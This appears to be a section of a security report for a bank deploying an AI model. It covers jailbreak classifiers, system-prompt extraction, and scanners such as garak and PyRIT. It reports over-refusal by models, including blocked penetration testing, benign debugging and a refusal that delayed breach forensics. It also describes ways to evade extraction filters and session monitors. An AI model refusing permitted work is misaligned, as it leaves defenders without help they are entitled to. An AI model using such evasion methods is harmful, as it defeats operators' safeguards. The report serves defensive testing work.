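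The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk" vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The compute figures are relative to the compute used by the last-generation system, not that of the guarded model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
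| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the last-generation system added roughly the 24% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final one would add less than 1%.

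The evidence on robustness is weaker. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. But if the final system were no more robust than the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced only 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, even if the attempts were independent. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

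Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The new architecture explains little of that fall, because their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how often a chemist is refused. The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

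OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Classifiers based on activations or on the conversation's subject select traffic for a slower model, which checks the response against a detailed policy and can block it. In some higher-risk uses, the system pauses the response while this check runs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

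### The cost to legitimate security work

Over-refusal is a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block all penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) until it has better ways to identify legitimate testers. It also added a wide "safety margin" that blocks many lower-risk requests, and some benign ones such as ordinary debugging, when they don't look clearly safe. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic reports that the newer model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

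Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how a model's refusal delayed the response to a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data.

OpenAI verifies users instead of trusting a claim in the prompt. With ordinary access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals, it completed 92%. Verification directly addresses the weakness in the Talos logs, though a criminal could still steal a verified account.

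OpenAI also tries to catch harmful projects that users split into steps that are each allowed. It can examine patterns across an account, apply stricter refusals to high-risk users and suspend accounts. A short scan from a new account may reveal little about these measures.

### How long current models hold out

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of its red team, reported that the team had broken every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

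The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the finding to certain kinds of malicious request. Providers concentrate their strongest classifiers on a few catastrophic risks, so the bank shouldn't expect a model to resist a question about forged papers for seven hours.

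As with prompt injection, more capable models aren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks. Davies found that capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and attributed gains in resistance to the engineering effort companies put into safeguards.

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

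Those figures predate GPT-6 Astra, which is much harder to jailbreak by OpenAI's own measurements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets specifically to break earlier models. Half of the prompts in those sets came from an attacker that had played no part in training, which guards against Astra having learned the test. Astra also improved on earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns, where OpenAI counted a model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed.

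These tests used the model without its production classifiers. OpenAI reports that part of its search for jailbreaks in the complete system used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Those criteria require an attack to unlock forbidden help and also consider how much it degrades the model's abilities, so lesser failures may have occurred.

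Anthropic's claim for Fable 5.1 also depends on a threshold. The company found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, but this doesn't rule out less serious ones. Its draft severity scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. On this scale, a jailbreak that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is far more severe than one that produces a rude poem, but a simple attack success rate counts each as one success.

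The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is a poor guide to the time needed to use one. An expert may spend seven hours finding it, but anyone who receives the method can repeat it in minutes until the provider blocks it. Resistance therefore also depends on how quickly the provider learns of the method and responds, which a one-off test doesn't measure.

### Why open-weight models differ

The provider of a closed model can block a newly discovered jailbreak for everyone by updating the classifiers behind its endpoint. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out external filters and train the model further to weaken its refusals. Such training is one way to make the uncensored models that Talos saw attackers adopt, and someone who has removed the refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

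A closed model's protections therefore matter most for abilities that open models lack. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The attackers in the Talos logs still used mostly closed models, perhaps because they were more capable or more convenient.

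If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the endpoint has no classifiers protecting it unless the bank installs them. A commercial service hosting the same model may add its own filters, so a good scan result there wouldn't necessarily apply to the bank's endpoint.

A scan of a closed endpoint may also record responses from a model other than the one it targets. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic's system falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

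## How are system prompts extracted, and what does a leaked one give away?

An extraction attack gets the model to put its system prompt, or the substance of it, into a response.

### Why a model reveals its instructions

Developers train models to quote, summarise, translate and answer questions about text in their context. These abilities work as well on the system prompt as on any other text, because the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. It has no separate store for instructions that it can follow but not repeat.

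The instruction hierarchy offers limited protection against extraction. If the bank's prompt doesn't mention confidentiality, a customer's request to see it conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, and a model that complies is arguably doing what it was trained to do. If the bank adds a line forbidding disclosure, the request does conflict, but the model still has to recognise it in every form it might take. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes extraction to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, two weaknesses that may also explain jailbreaks.

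Better training can't entirely solve this, because the bank wrote the prompt to change the assistant's behavior, and customers can see that behavior. If the assistant discusses cards but declines to discuss investments, anyone who asks about both learns one of its rules.

A system prompt can leak in two ways. In verbatim leakage, the response contains the prompt's own words. In reconstruction, the attacker asks many questions that look harmless one at a time, about what the assistant can do or how it would treat a certain case, and pieces the rules together from the answers. In some published methods, the attacker never mentions the instructions and uses a second model to infer the prompt from ordinary responses.

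In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues used an automated agent to extract system prompts from 41 models, and it obtained reconstructions far more often than the actual text. Only one model, Grok, returned the text of its prompt. About 29% of the models returned detailed descriptions of rules and priorities, and 68% returned little more than an identity and some general principles. A detector that searches responses for sentences from the prompt would miss nearly all of these disclosures.

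### Scoring a leak when the true prompt is known

A bank that tests its own assistant has the real prompt and can compare it with the response. The strictest test is an exact match. A more forgiving one, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by the length of the prompt:

ROUGE-L recall = LCS(P, R) / |P|

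Here P is the prompt, R is the response, LCS is the number of words in that shared series and |P| is the number of words in the prompt. Testers usually count the attack as a success if the score is above a set threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.9.

Testers measure semantic similarity to try to catch paraphrases of the system prompt. A program converts the prompt and the response into lists of numbers called embeddings and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts with similar content. Testers can also ask another model whether the response preserves the prompt's meaning, or count how many of the prompt's key instructions the response contains.

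These measures can give very different results. Suppose the bank's prompt contains the nine-word rule "Refund any fee below £40 without asking a manager." The rule contains two key facts: the threshold is £40, and refunds below it don't need a manager's approval.

| Response | ROUGE-L recall | Key facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| "Never refund any fee below £40 without asking a manager." | 9/9 = 100% | 1 of 2 |
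| "Staff can return charges under forty pounds with no approval from a supervisor." | 1/9 = 11% | 2 of 2 |

The first response contains every word of the prompt but states the opposite rule, while the second reveals the full rule even though the only word it shares with the prompt is "a".

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give a similar example, in which a version that reversed each instruction scored 84 on ROUGE-L and one that preserved the substance scored 27. They prefer to measure the similarity between whole texts, along with the share of a prompt's structural keywords (roles, domain terms, operations and constraints) that the attacker recovered. Keywords are a better guide than filler words, but they wouldn't expose the reversal in the bank example, because the reversed version still contains "refund", "£40"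 and "manager".

Whether a scan detects a leak can depend on how it measures one. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested GPT-5-mini with a set of polite requests for its instructions. None of the attacks succeeded when measured by word overlap, but a judge model classified 54% of them as having obtained a paraphrase of the prompt.

### Scoring a leak when the true prompt is unknown

An outsider has no original prompt to compare an extracted one with, so Zheng and colleagues checked whether repeated extractions agreed. The reasoning is that a model making up a prompt would probably produce a different one each time. They measured the similarity between attempts that used the same technique and between attempts that used different ones, then averaged the two. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a success.

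All 41 models passed, which Zheng and colleagues report as 100% extraction success, but the team may not have recovered 41 system prompts. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and a bare model endpoint may have no system prompt. A model without one could still describe its supposed instructions in the same generic terms every time. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training data contaminated with other models' output. If so, at least part of what those models "disclosed" came from training rather than a hidden prompt.

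The method looks much better where its results could be checked against a reference prompt. In controlled tests with a known prompt, agreement between attempts correlated strongly with their similarity to the real prompt (r = 0.94). The agent's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one published by Grok's developer, xAI. For a component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the similarity was 0.94 to a prompt that other people had obtained by unpacking the software. If a system prompt exists, agreement between attempts is decent evidence that the extracted text is accurate, but it can't establish that there is a prompt.

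### Does it help to forbid disclosure?

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested such defences using 14 categories of attack on seven models and prompts from 197 real customised chatbots. An attack counted as successful if ROUGE-L recall exceeded 0.8. Without a defence, every model had at least one attack that worked on 84% or more of the prompts.

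Adding defensive text cut GPT-4's worst-case extraction rate from 99% to 3%, averaged over 14 defences, but cut the rate for the open-weight Llama 2 only from 95% to 90%. Longer defences worked better than short ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 obeyed the added text where other models didn't because OpenAI had trained it more heavily on safety instructions. But the benchmark counted only near-verbatim copies as leaks, so GPT-4 might have paraphrased its prompt in some of the cases counted as safe.

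*Just Ask* measures similarity instead, and its results are far less encouraging. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts and attacked the models under three conditions: no defence, a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and a long defence that described each type of attack and how to respond to it.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Attack-aware defence |
|---|---|---|---|
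| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, although it slightly increased similarity for Claude Opus 4.5. The attack-aware defence reduced average similarity by 18.4%. That figure may overstate how well the defence works, because the defence described the same catalogue of attacks that the agent was using.

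Two texts on the same subject are somewhat similar even if neither reveals anything about the other, so a similarity of 0.587 doesn't mean that 59% of the prompt leaked. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a chatbot for warehouse stock only offered to help with stock queries, yet its response had a similarity of about 0.30 to its system prompt. If a response that leaked nothing would also have a similarity of 0.30 in *Just Ask* (a guess, since the prompts and perhaps the embeddings were different), the attack-aware defence would have removed nearly a third of the similarity above that level.

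Li and colleagues also tested an instruction-based defence and found that it greatly weakened the attacks. Their own method, the strongest of six, recovered 49.9% of the structural keywords from GPT-4o's prompts without the defence and 14.6% with it.

Much of the apparent contradiction with *Just Ask* comes from the metric. Keyword recovery fell by 71%, but similarity fell by only 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6, which is fairly close to the 6.0% in *Just Ask*. Presumably the model's answers still showed what kind of assistant it was but revealed fewer of its specific rules. The drop in keyword recovery matters more for the bank, because customers already know they are talking to a bank's assistant.

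The attackers differed as well. Li and colleagues didn't design any of their attacks to get past a defence, and they stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure once the service detected and refused it. The agent in *Just Ask* could try another approach after a refusal. Li and colleagues also used an older target model. Their result shows that an instruction can stop an attacker who isn't expecting one, but it is weak evidence of how well one works against a persistent attacker.

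Two of the six attacks recovered slightly more keywords with the defence than without it, though they recovered very little in either case. Both infer the prompt from ordinary responses, such as the assistant's description of itself, so an instruction to refuse requests for the prompt may never apply.

Better wording can make a defence more effective. Jawad and Brunel had a model write candidate defences, tested them against 50 attacks and repeatedly refined the best ones. On one set of application prompts, a plain instruction reduced the judged success rate of the *Raccoon* attacks on GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 51%, while the optimised text reduced it to 5%. The attacks used for this evaluation were different from those used in the search, but they were not adapted to the new defence.

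Jawad and Brunel also tried an output filter that blocked any response containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It cut the same success rate from 59% to 3%. When the attacks asked for the answer in another language, the filter reduced the rate only from 59% to 48%, because a translation shares few five-word sequences with the original.

### Watching the whole session

A filter that examines one message at a time can't detect an attempt to reconstruct the system prompt through many innocent-looking questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which tracks the session. It runs at the application's gateway and checks each user query before the model receives it, without needing access to the system prompt or the responses.

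AdvGuard first gives each query a risk score and blocks any that score above 0.8. It then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold calibrated on 10,000 harmless queries. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a growing cluster of linked queries. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each cluster and, once a cluster has at least 30 queries, uses a statistical test to check whether the total is unusually high.

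A customer who spends an hour rewording a complaint letter would also produce a cluster of similar queries, so a high total doesn't prove an attack. A small neural network therefore checks how the links in the cluster are arranged. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on traffic with one attack query for every nine harmless ones, using attacks from four published methods. AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. On the method that was hardest for existing filters to detect, PromptGuard 2 caught about 35% of attacks and LLM Guard about 71%. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average. Even a low false positive rate matters here, because a wrongly flagged customer can lose the whole session, not just one message.

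Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard against two adaptive attacks on four models. The attacks reconstructed 73% to 95% of the prompts exactly without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. The models were small or old, including GPT-2 from 2019, so the results don't show how much a current model would leak in the same setting.

The bigger problem is that some of the test attacks were unusually easy to detect. One of the four methods develops its queries on a substitute model, so a real attacker could do most of the work privately and send only the best queries to the target. In the detection tests, Nayan and colleagues sent the target every candidate query, which gave AdvGuard far more to detect.

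Many real extractions would also finish before AdvGuard analysed a cluster, because it needs 30 related queries to do so. In *Just Ask*, 33 of the 41 models answered a single direct request, the average extraction took 2.8 turns, and the agent was limited to 20 attempts per model. Against such an attacker, AdvGuard would depend on its first stage alone, which detected at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests but only 69% when Nayan and colleagues mixed them into ordinary conversations.

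An attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, which AdvGuard treats as unrelated, or vary the wording enough to avoid forming a cluster. AdvGuard also can't inspect instructions that arrive through retrieved documents or tools. Nayan and colleagues argue that evading AdvGuard makes an attack slower and more expensive. That is probably true of long reconstructions, but it wouldn't hinder an attacker who needs only one response.

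### How much does a leak matter?

Leaked system prompts raise two main concerns. Jawad and Brunel call the prompt the "secret sauce" of many commercial products, because it may be most of what distinguishes an application from the general model underneath. A competitor who obtains it gets months of refinement with almost none of the work. Zheng and colleagues are more concerned that extraction serves as reconnaissance for later attacks, since a prompt can reveal when the model makes exceptions to its safety rules and which tools it can call.

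Li and colleagues tried to measure this second danger. They attacked a chatbot with a prompt injection that succeeded 13% of the time. When they added the extracted prompt to the injection, its success rate rose to as much as 77%.

That overstates the value of the leak, because the two injections were also worded differently, and Li and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the extracted text. One extraction method recovered only 0.3% of the prompt's keywords, yet injections using its output succeeded 41% of the time. Much of the increase may therefore have been unrelated to knowing the prompt. Better extractions did generally lead to more successful injections, so the leaked information probably helped somewhat.

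The opposing view is that a system prompt shouldn't contain anything that needs to stay secret. OWASP's advice on hidden context reflects this view, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". xAI has published Grok's system prompt on GitHub, where competitors and attackers can read it. This shows that at least one major provider is willing to run a product without a secret prompt, though it doesn't prove that publication is harmless.

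The second view is the better guide for security. If the bank's server enforces the refund limit, a customer who learns the limit can ask for refunds just below it but can't exceed it. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the customer learns from the leak which rule to attack, but the lack of server enforcement was already a flaw before the leak.

This advice doesn't address the commercial objection. A prompt without passwords can still be expensive to write, and its owner may not want a competitor to have it.

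### The trade-secret lawsuits

OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI assistant for doctors, has taken that objection to court. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that a Pathway co-founder had repeatedly tried to get the assistant to reveal its full prompt. In June it filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health.

US law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and others can't readily obtain it by proper means. Taking a product apart to learn how it works is generally proper. Pathway (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret and that the federal computer fraud law doesn't apply to public websites. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the defendants also argued that the prompt wasn't secret because anyone could ask the assistant for it. OpenEvidence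 then amended its complaint and dropped the trade-secret claim.

None of the three suits produced a ruling on whether extraction is an improper way to acquire a trade secret. OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway after Doximity bought the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It then settled with Veracity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

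The Doximity case went furthest. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. OpenEvidence had dropped its trade-secret claim in this case too. In January 2026 a judge let its remaining claims proceed, including computer fraud and breach of contract, along with Doximity's counterclaims (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). The companies settled that October (何, 2026; Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

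Lawyers disagree less than the arguments in court might suggest. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from another law firm, notes that no court has definitively decided the question but argues that existing legal authority favours the owners of the prompts. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) accepts that whatever an assistant reveals on request might count as readily obtainable, but adds that courts could still find the method of extraction improper, especially if the platform's terms of use forbid it.

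The bank's terms of use may therefore protect its prompt better in court than the model does against extraction. Even if an instruction not to reveal the prompt stops few attackers, it might have some legal value as evidence that the bank tried to keep the prompt secret. But a company that takes the security advice as far as publishing its prompt can no longer claim that the text is a trade secret.

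## How does a scanner test a model endpoint?

NVIDIA's free program garak is one of the most widely used scanners. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues introduced it in *garak* (2024) and modelled it on Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets of data and analysing the replies.

### The parts of a scan

To scan the model behind its assistant, the bank gives garak the endpoint's address and an access key. A component called the generator sends each prompt, retries if the endpoint is busy, and returns the response. The target can be the provider's bare model or the bank's complete application, but only a scan of the application tests the bank's own refund rules.

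Each probe produces attacks that target one kind of weakness, and determines what to send and how often. By mid-2026 garak had more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Besides jailbreaking, prompt injection and system prompt extraction, they cover problems such as toxic language, false claims and recommendations of software packages that don't exist. garak runs every active probe unless the tester selects a subset, so a default scan covers much more than security.

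Buffs can change the prompts before the generator sends them, for example by paraphrasing or translating them. A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language, and a scan without a translation buff would miss this.

garak stores each prompt and the responses to it in a record that garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls an "attempt". Detectors then give each response a score from 0 (no sign of the failure) to 1 (a successful attack). Each probe comes with a list of suitable detectors, which garak looks up as it runs. Finally, an evaluator counts the passes and failures for each pair of probe and detector. The tester gets a summary, a log of every prompt and response, and a shorter log of the flagged ones, which a person can read to weed out mistakes.

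### Static, dynamic and adaptive probes

A static probe sends prompts from a fixed list. Every scan sends the same prompts, so the bank can compare results from before and after the provider updates the model. But a static probe finds only the weaknesses that its prompts trigger, and a model may pass because its developers trained it on that list.

A dynamic probe creates new prompts during the scan by filling in templates or having a model write them. It can adapt the attacks to the application, and developers can't train on the exact wording in advance. But it doesn't use the target's responses, so it can't follow up on an attack that nearly worked. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks more simply, into static attacks and attacks that a model writes during the scan.

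An adaptive probe chooses each prompt based on earlier responses, so it can find weaknesses that appear only over several turns, such as susceptibility to gradual escalation. Derczynski and colleagues built one by training GPT-2 on conversations in which other models had produced toxic text. It drew toxic responses from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B.

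Those targets are long out of date, but the experiment exposed a lasting problem with the attacker's training data. The conversations came from a public dataset that developers also use to teach models what not to write, so the targets may already have learned to resist that style of attack. To keep up, garak can retrain the attacker on attacks that succeeded in its own scans.

Adaptive probes cost more to run, and two runs rarely send the same prompts. If the success rate falls after an update, the model may have improved or the attacker may have happened to generate weaker prompts. The bank would therefore do well to use static probes to check for known problems after each update and adaptive ones to look for new problems. Even together they can't establish that an endpoint is safe, because nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses. Derczynski and colleagues also leave flaws in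 the surrounding software, such as poor access controls, outside garak's scope.

### How detectors recognise a successful attack

Injection is the easiest of the three attacks to detect automatically. The probe plants an instruction to include a particular marker in the response, and garak's detector searches for that marker. If the endpoint is a bare model, the probe also has to supply a trusted task for the planted text to override. A marker in the response shows that outside text controlled what the model wrote, but the tester would have to check the record of tool calls to see whether the same text could have opened a dispute at the bank.

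Garak checks whether a jailbreak worked by looking for refusals, because no marker can show whether a response contains forbidden help. One detector, which works only in English, searches for phrases ChatGPT used to decline requests and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A newer detector is a small language model trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to distinguish refusals from other responses. Both detectors can count an evasive, wrong or useless answer as a successful jailbreak because the model didn't refuse.

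A model judge can address this by reading the request and the response, deciding whether the answer actually helps, and explaining its decision. But judging every response with another model is slower and more expensive, and judges make mistakes too.

For extraction, garak's probe supplies its own system prompts. By default it takes 50 from public collections, gives them to the model and tries to get them back. The garak detector then divides the prompt into overlapping sequences of four characters and calculates

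score = sequences that also appear in the response / all sequences in the prompt

A complete copy scores 1.0, and a response that shares only some phrases scores about 0.5. An exact excerpt receives 0.95 even if it is short, because the endpoint's length limit may have cut off a longer leak. Like ROUGE-L recall, this score misses most paraphrases and can't detect when a rule has been reversed.

The result shows how well the model protects sample prompts, which may be quite different from the bank's. Promptfoo's *Prompt Extraction Plugin* requires the tester to supply the application's real system prompt. garak tags its extraction probe as "LLM01", so a report grouped by OWASP category lists system prompt leaks under Prompt Injection.

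A detector can also count an attack as successful when the model would have behaved the same way without it. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which was still experimental in July 2026, describes how to deal with this by separating the technique, such as role-play, from the behaviour the tester wants to provoke, and checking whether the model shows that behaviour without an attack. Suppose the bank's assistant must not give investment advice. If the bare model gives such advice to anyone who asks, a role-play prompt that obtains it hasn't defeated a safeguard, and the bank's problem is a missing rule.

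### From flagged responses to an attack success rate

Suppose a probe sends 40 prompts and the endpoint answers each one five times, garak's default. Repeating a prompt is useful because the model may refuse once and comply the next time. The detector flags 12 of the 200 responses, and those 12 come from nine prompts.

The attack success rate depends on what counts as one attack. If each response counts as one attack, the rate is 12/200, or 6%. If each prompt counts as one attack with five attempts, the rate is 9/40, or 22.5%. Both are correct, so a report has to state which definition it uses.

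garak's *Reporting* calls the rate per prompt "hit@k", where k is the number of attempts. For a prompt with n responses, c of them flagged, the chance that k responses picked at random include at least one flagged response is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. garak averages this over all the prompts. If six of the nine prompts produced one flagged response each and the other three produced two each, the results are:

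| Attempts per prompt (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit@k | 6.0% | 11.3% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 22.5% |

The 6% figure gives little idea of how the successes are spread across prompts. The 12 flagged responses could come from three prompts, for a hit@5 of 7.5%, or from 12 prompts, for a hit@5 of 30%. In the first case the provider has a few reliable jailbreaks to fix, while in the second many prompts work occasionally and an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through.

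The rate per prompt better reflects the risk from someone who can retry, such as a customer typing into the chat. A merchant who plants a payment description that the assistant reads only once gets one attempt, so the rate per response is closer to that merchant's chance of success.

A rate measured on forty prompts is also imprecise. If the prompts were a random sample of possible attacks, the 95% confidence interval around 22.5% would run from about 12% to 38%. garak calculates a confidence interval for the rate per response when it has at least 30 results. Unless garak has figures for a detector's accuracy, the calculation treats the detector as perfect, although detector errors can change a result considerably.

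Garak's results screen shows how many responses passed, such as 840/840, so a high number is good. The total excludes responses that the detector can't score. If 20 of the 200 responses in the example were unusable, the rate would be 12/180, or 6.7%.

garak also grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), both in absolute terms and relative to other recently tested models. An average relative grade can still mean a high attack success rate if the other models did badly too. For a group of tests, garak reports the lowest grade instead of the average, so that good results can't hide a serious failure.

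### A complete scan of six models

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used garak to test whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are easier to attack than other models. They tested one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model from each of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. The scan used 35 probes in seven categories and sampled each probe three times per model. On average, 42.51% of attacks succeeded against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others.

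| Category | Probes | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (code that attacks visitors to a web page) | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Control codes that can hijack a terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Automated jailbreak search (Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
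| Adversarial suffix (a string added to the end of a request) | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |

The small overall advantage for reasoning models depends on the mix of probes. Nearly half were role-play jailbreaks, while TAP and the adversarial suffix, which worked much better against reasoning models than against the others, had one probe each. If each category counts equally, the averages become 45.1% for reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, and the advantage disappears. Neither weighting suits the bank, which should give more weight to the failures that would harm it most. The scan also didn't test system prompt extraction, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether a model leaks its system prompt.

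The results for TAP varied widely between model families. Its success rate was 3.7% on DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but 48.1% on the non-reasoning Llama model and 25.9% on its reasoning counterpart. All six TAP rates are multiples of 1/27, which would fit nine prompts sampled three times each. If so, the scan probably replayed jailbreaks from an earlier search instead of running a new one against each model. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is too large to be sampling noise, but it may reflect those few prompts more than the strength of adaptive attacks in general.

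Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may try to interpret a strange suffix that other models ignore. The scan can't test that explanation, because the paired models also differ in size or training, which could have affected the results. Meta's ordinary Llama model had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while NVIDIA's reasoning version had 49 billion. In the Qwen family, the non-reasoning model specialised in code.

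All six models date from between September 2024 and March 2025, so the rates aren't a guide to current models. The study is more useful for showing how an average can hide specific weaknesses. A bank choosing a DeepSeek model by its overall rate would have picked R1, at 34.9% against 39.1%, even though R1 was far more vulnerable to two of the seven kinds of attack.

### How garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo differ

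garak is mainly a library of ready-made tests. Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a construction kit. It began as a set of scripts for the company's own red team, which had used it in more than 100 operations by October 2024, as Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues report in *PyRIT* (2024). The tester describes an objective and chooses an attacker model, a target and a scorer, which decides whether the objective has been achieved. The attacker model writes a message, PyRIT sends it to the target, and the scorer judges the response. If the attack has failed, the attacker model tries again with the conversation so far as a guide, until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

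Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, a ten-level game from the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password, with stronger defences at each level. An attacker based on GPT-4o obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. It had access to the full history of its attempts, but Gandalf treated every message as a new conversation. The bank's assistant receives the earlier turns of a chat, so it would have a better chance of detecting repeated attempts.

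According to Microsoft, a PyRIT target can be something other than a model, such as a storage account that a model reads later. This lets a tester plant hostile text in one place and observe the effect in another. The bank could test malicious payment descriptions this way.

Promptfoo generates tests from the tester's description of what the application is for, who uses it, and what those users may see and do. Plugins, each for one type of risk, produce attacks that fit the description, and "strategies" rework these attacks using known techniques. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, and its *Red team Configuration* gives a default of five tests for each plugin selected. A model then grades the responses.

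The bank's description of its assistant might state that customers are allowed to see only their own transactions. Promptfoo could then generate requests for other people's transactions, probably worded to suit this assistant better than prompts from a general library. Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains that the description guides both the attacks and the grading. If the bank leaves out a rule, Promptfoo may never test it, and the grader may pass a response that breaks it.

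| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Mostly a library of probes | An attacker model or stored prompts | A model that works from a description |
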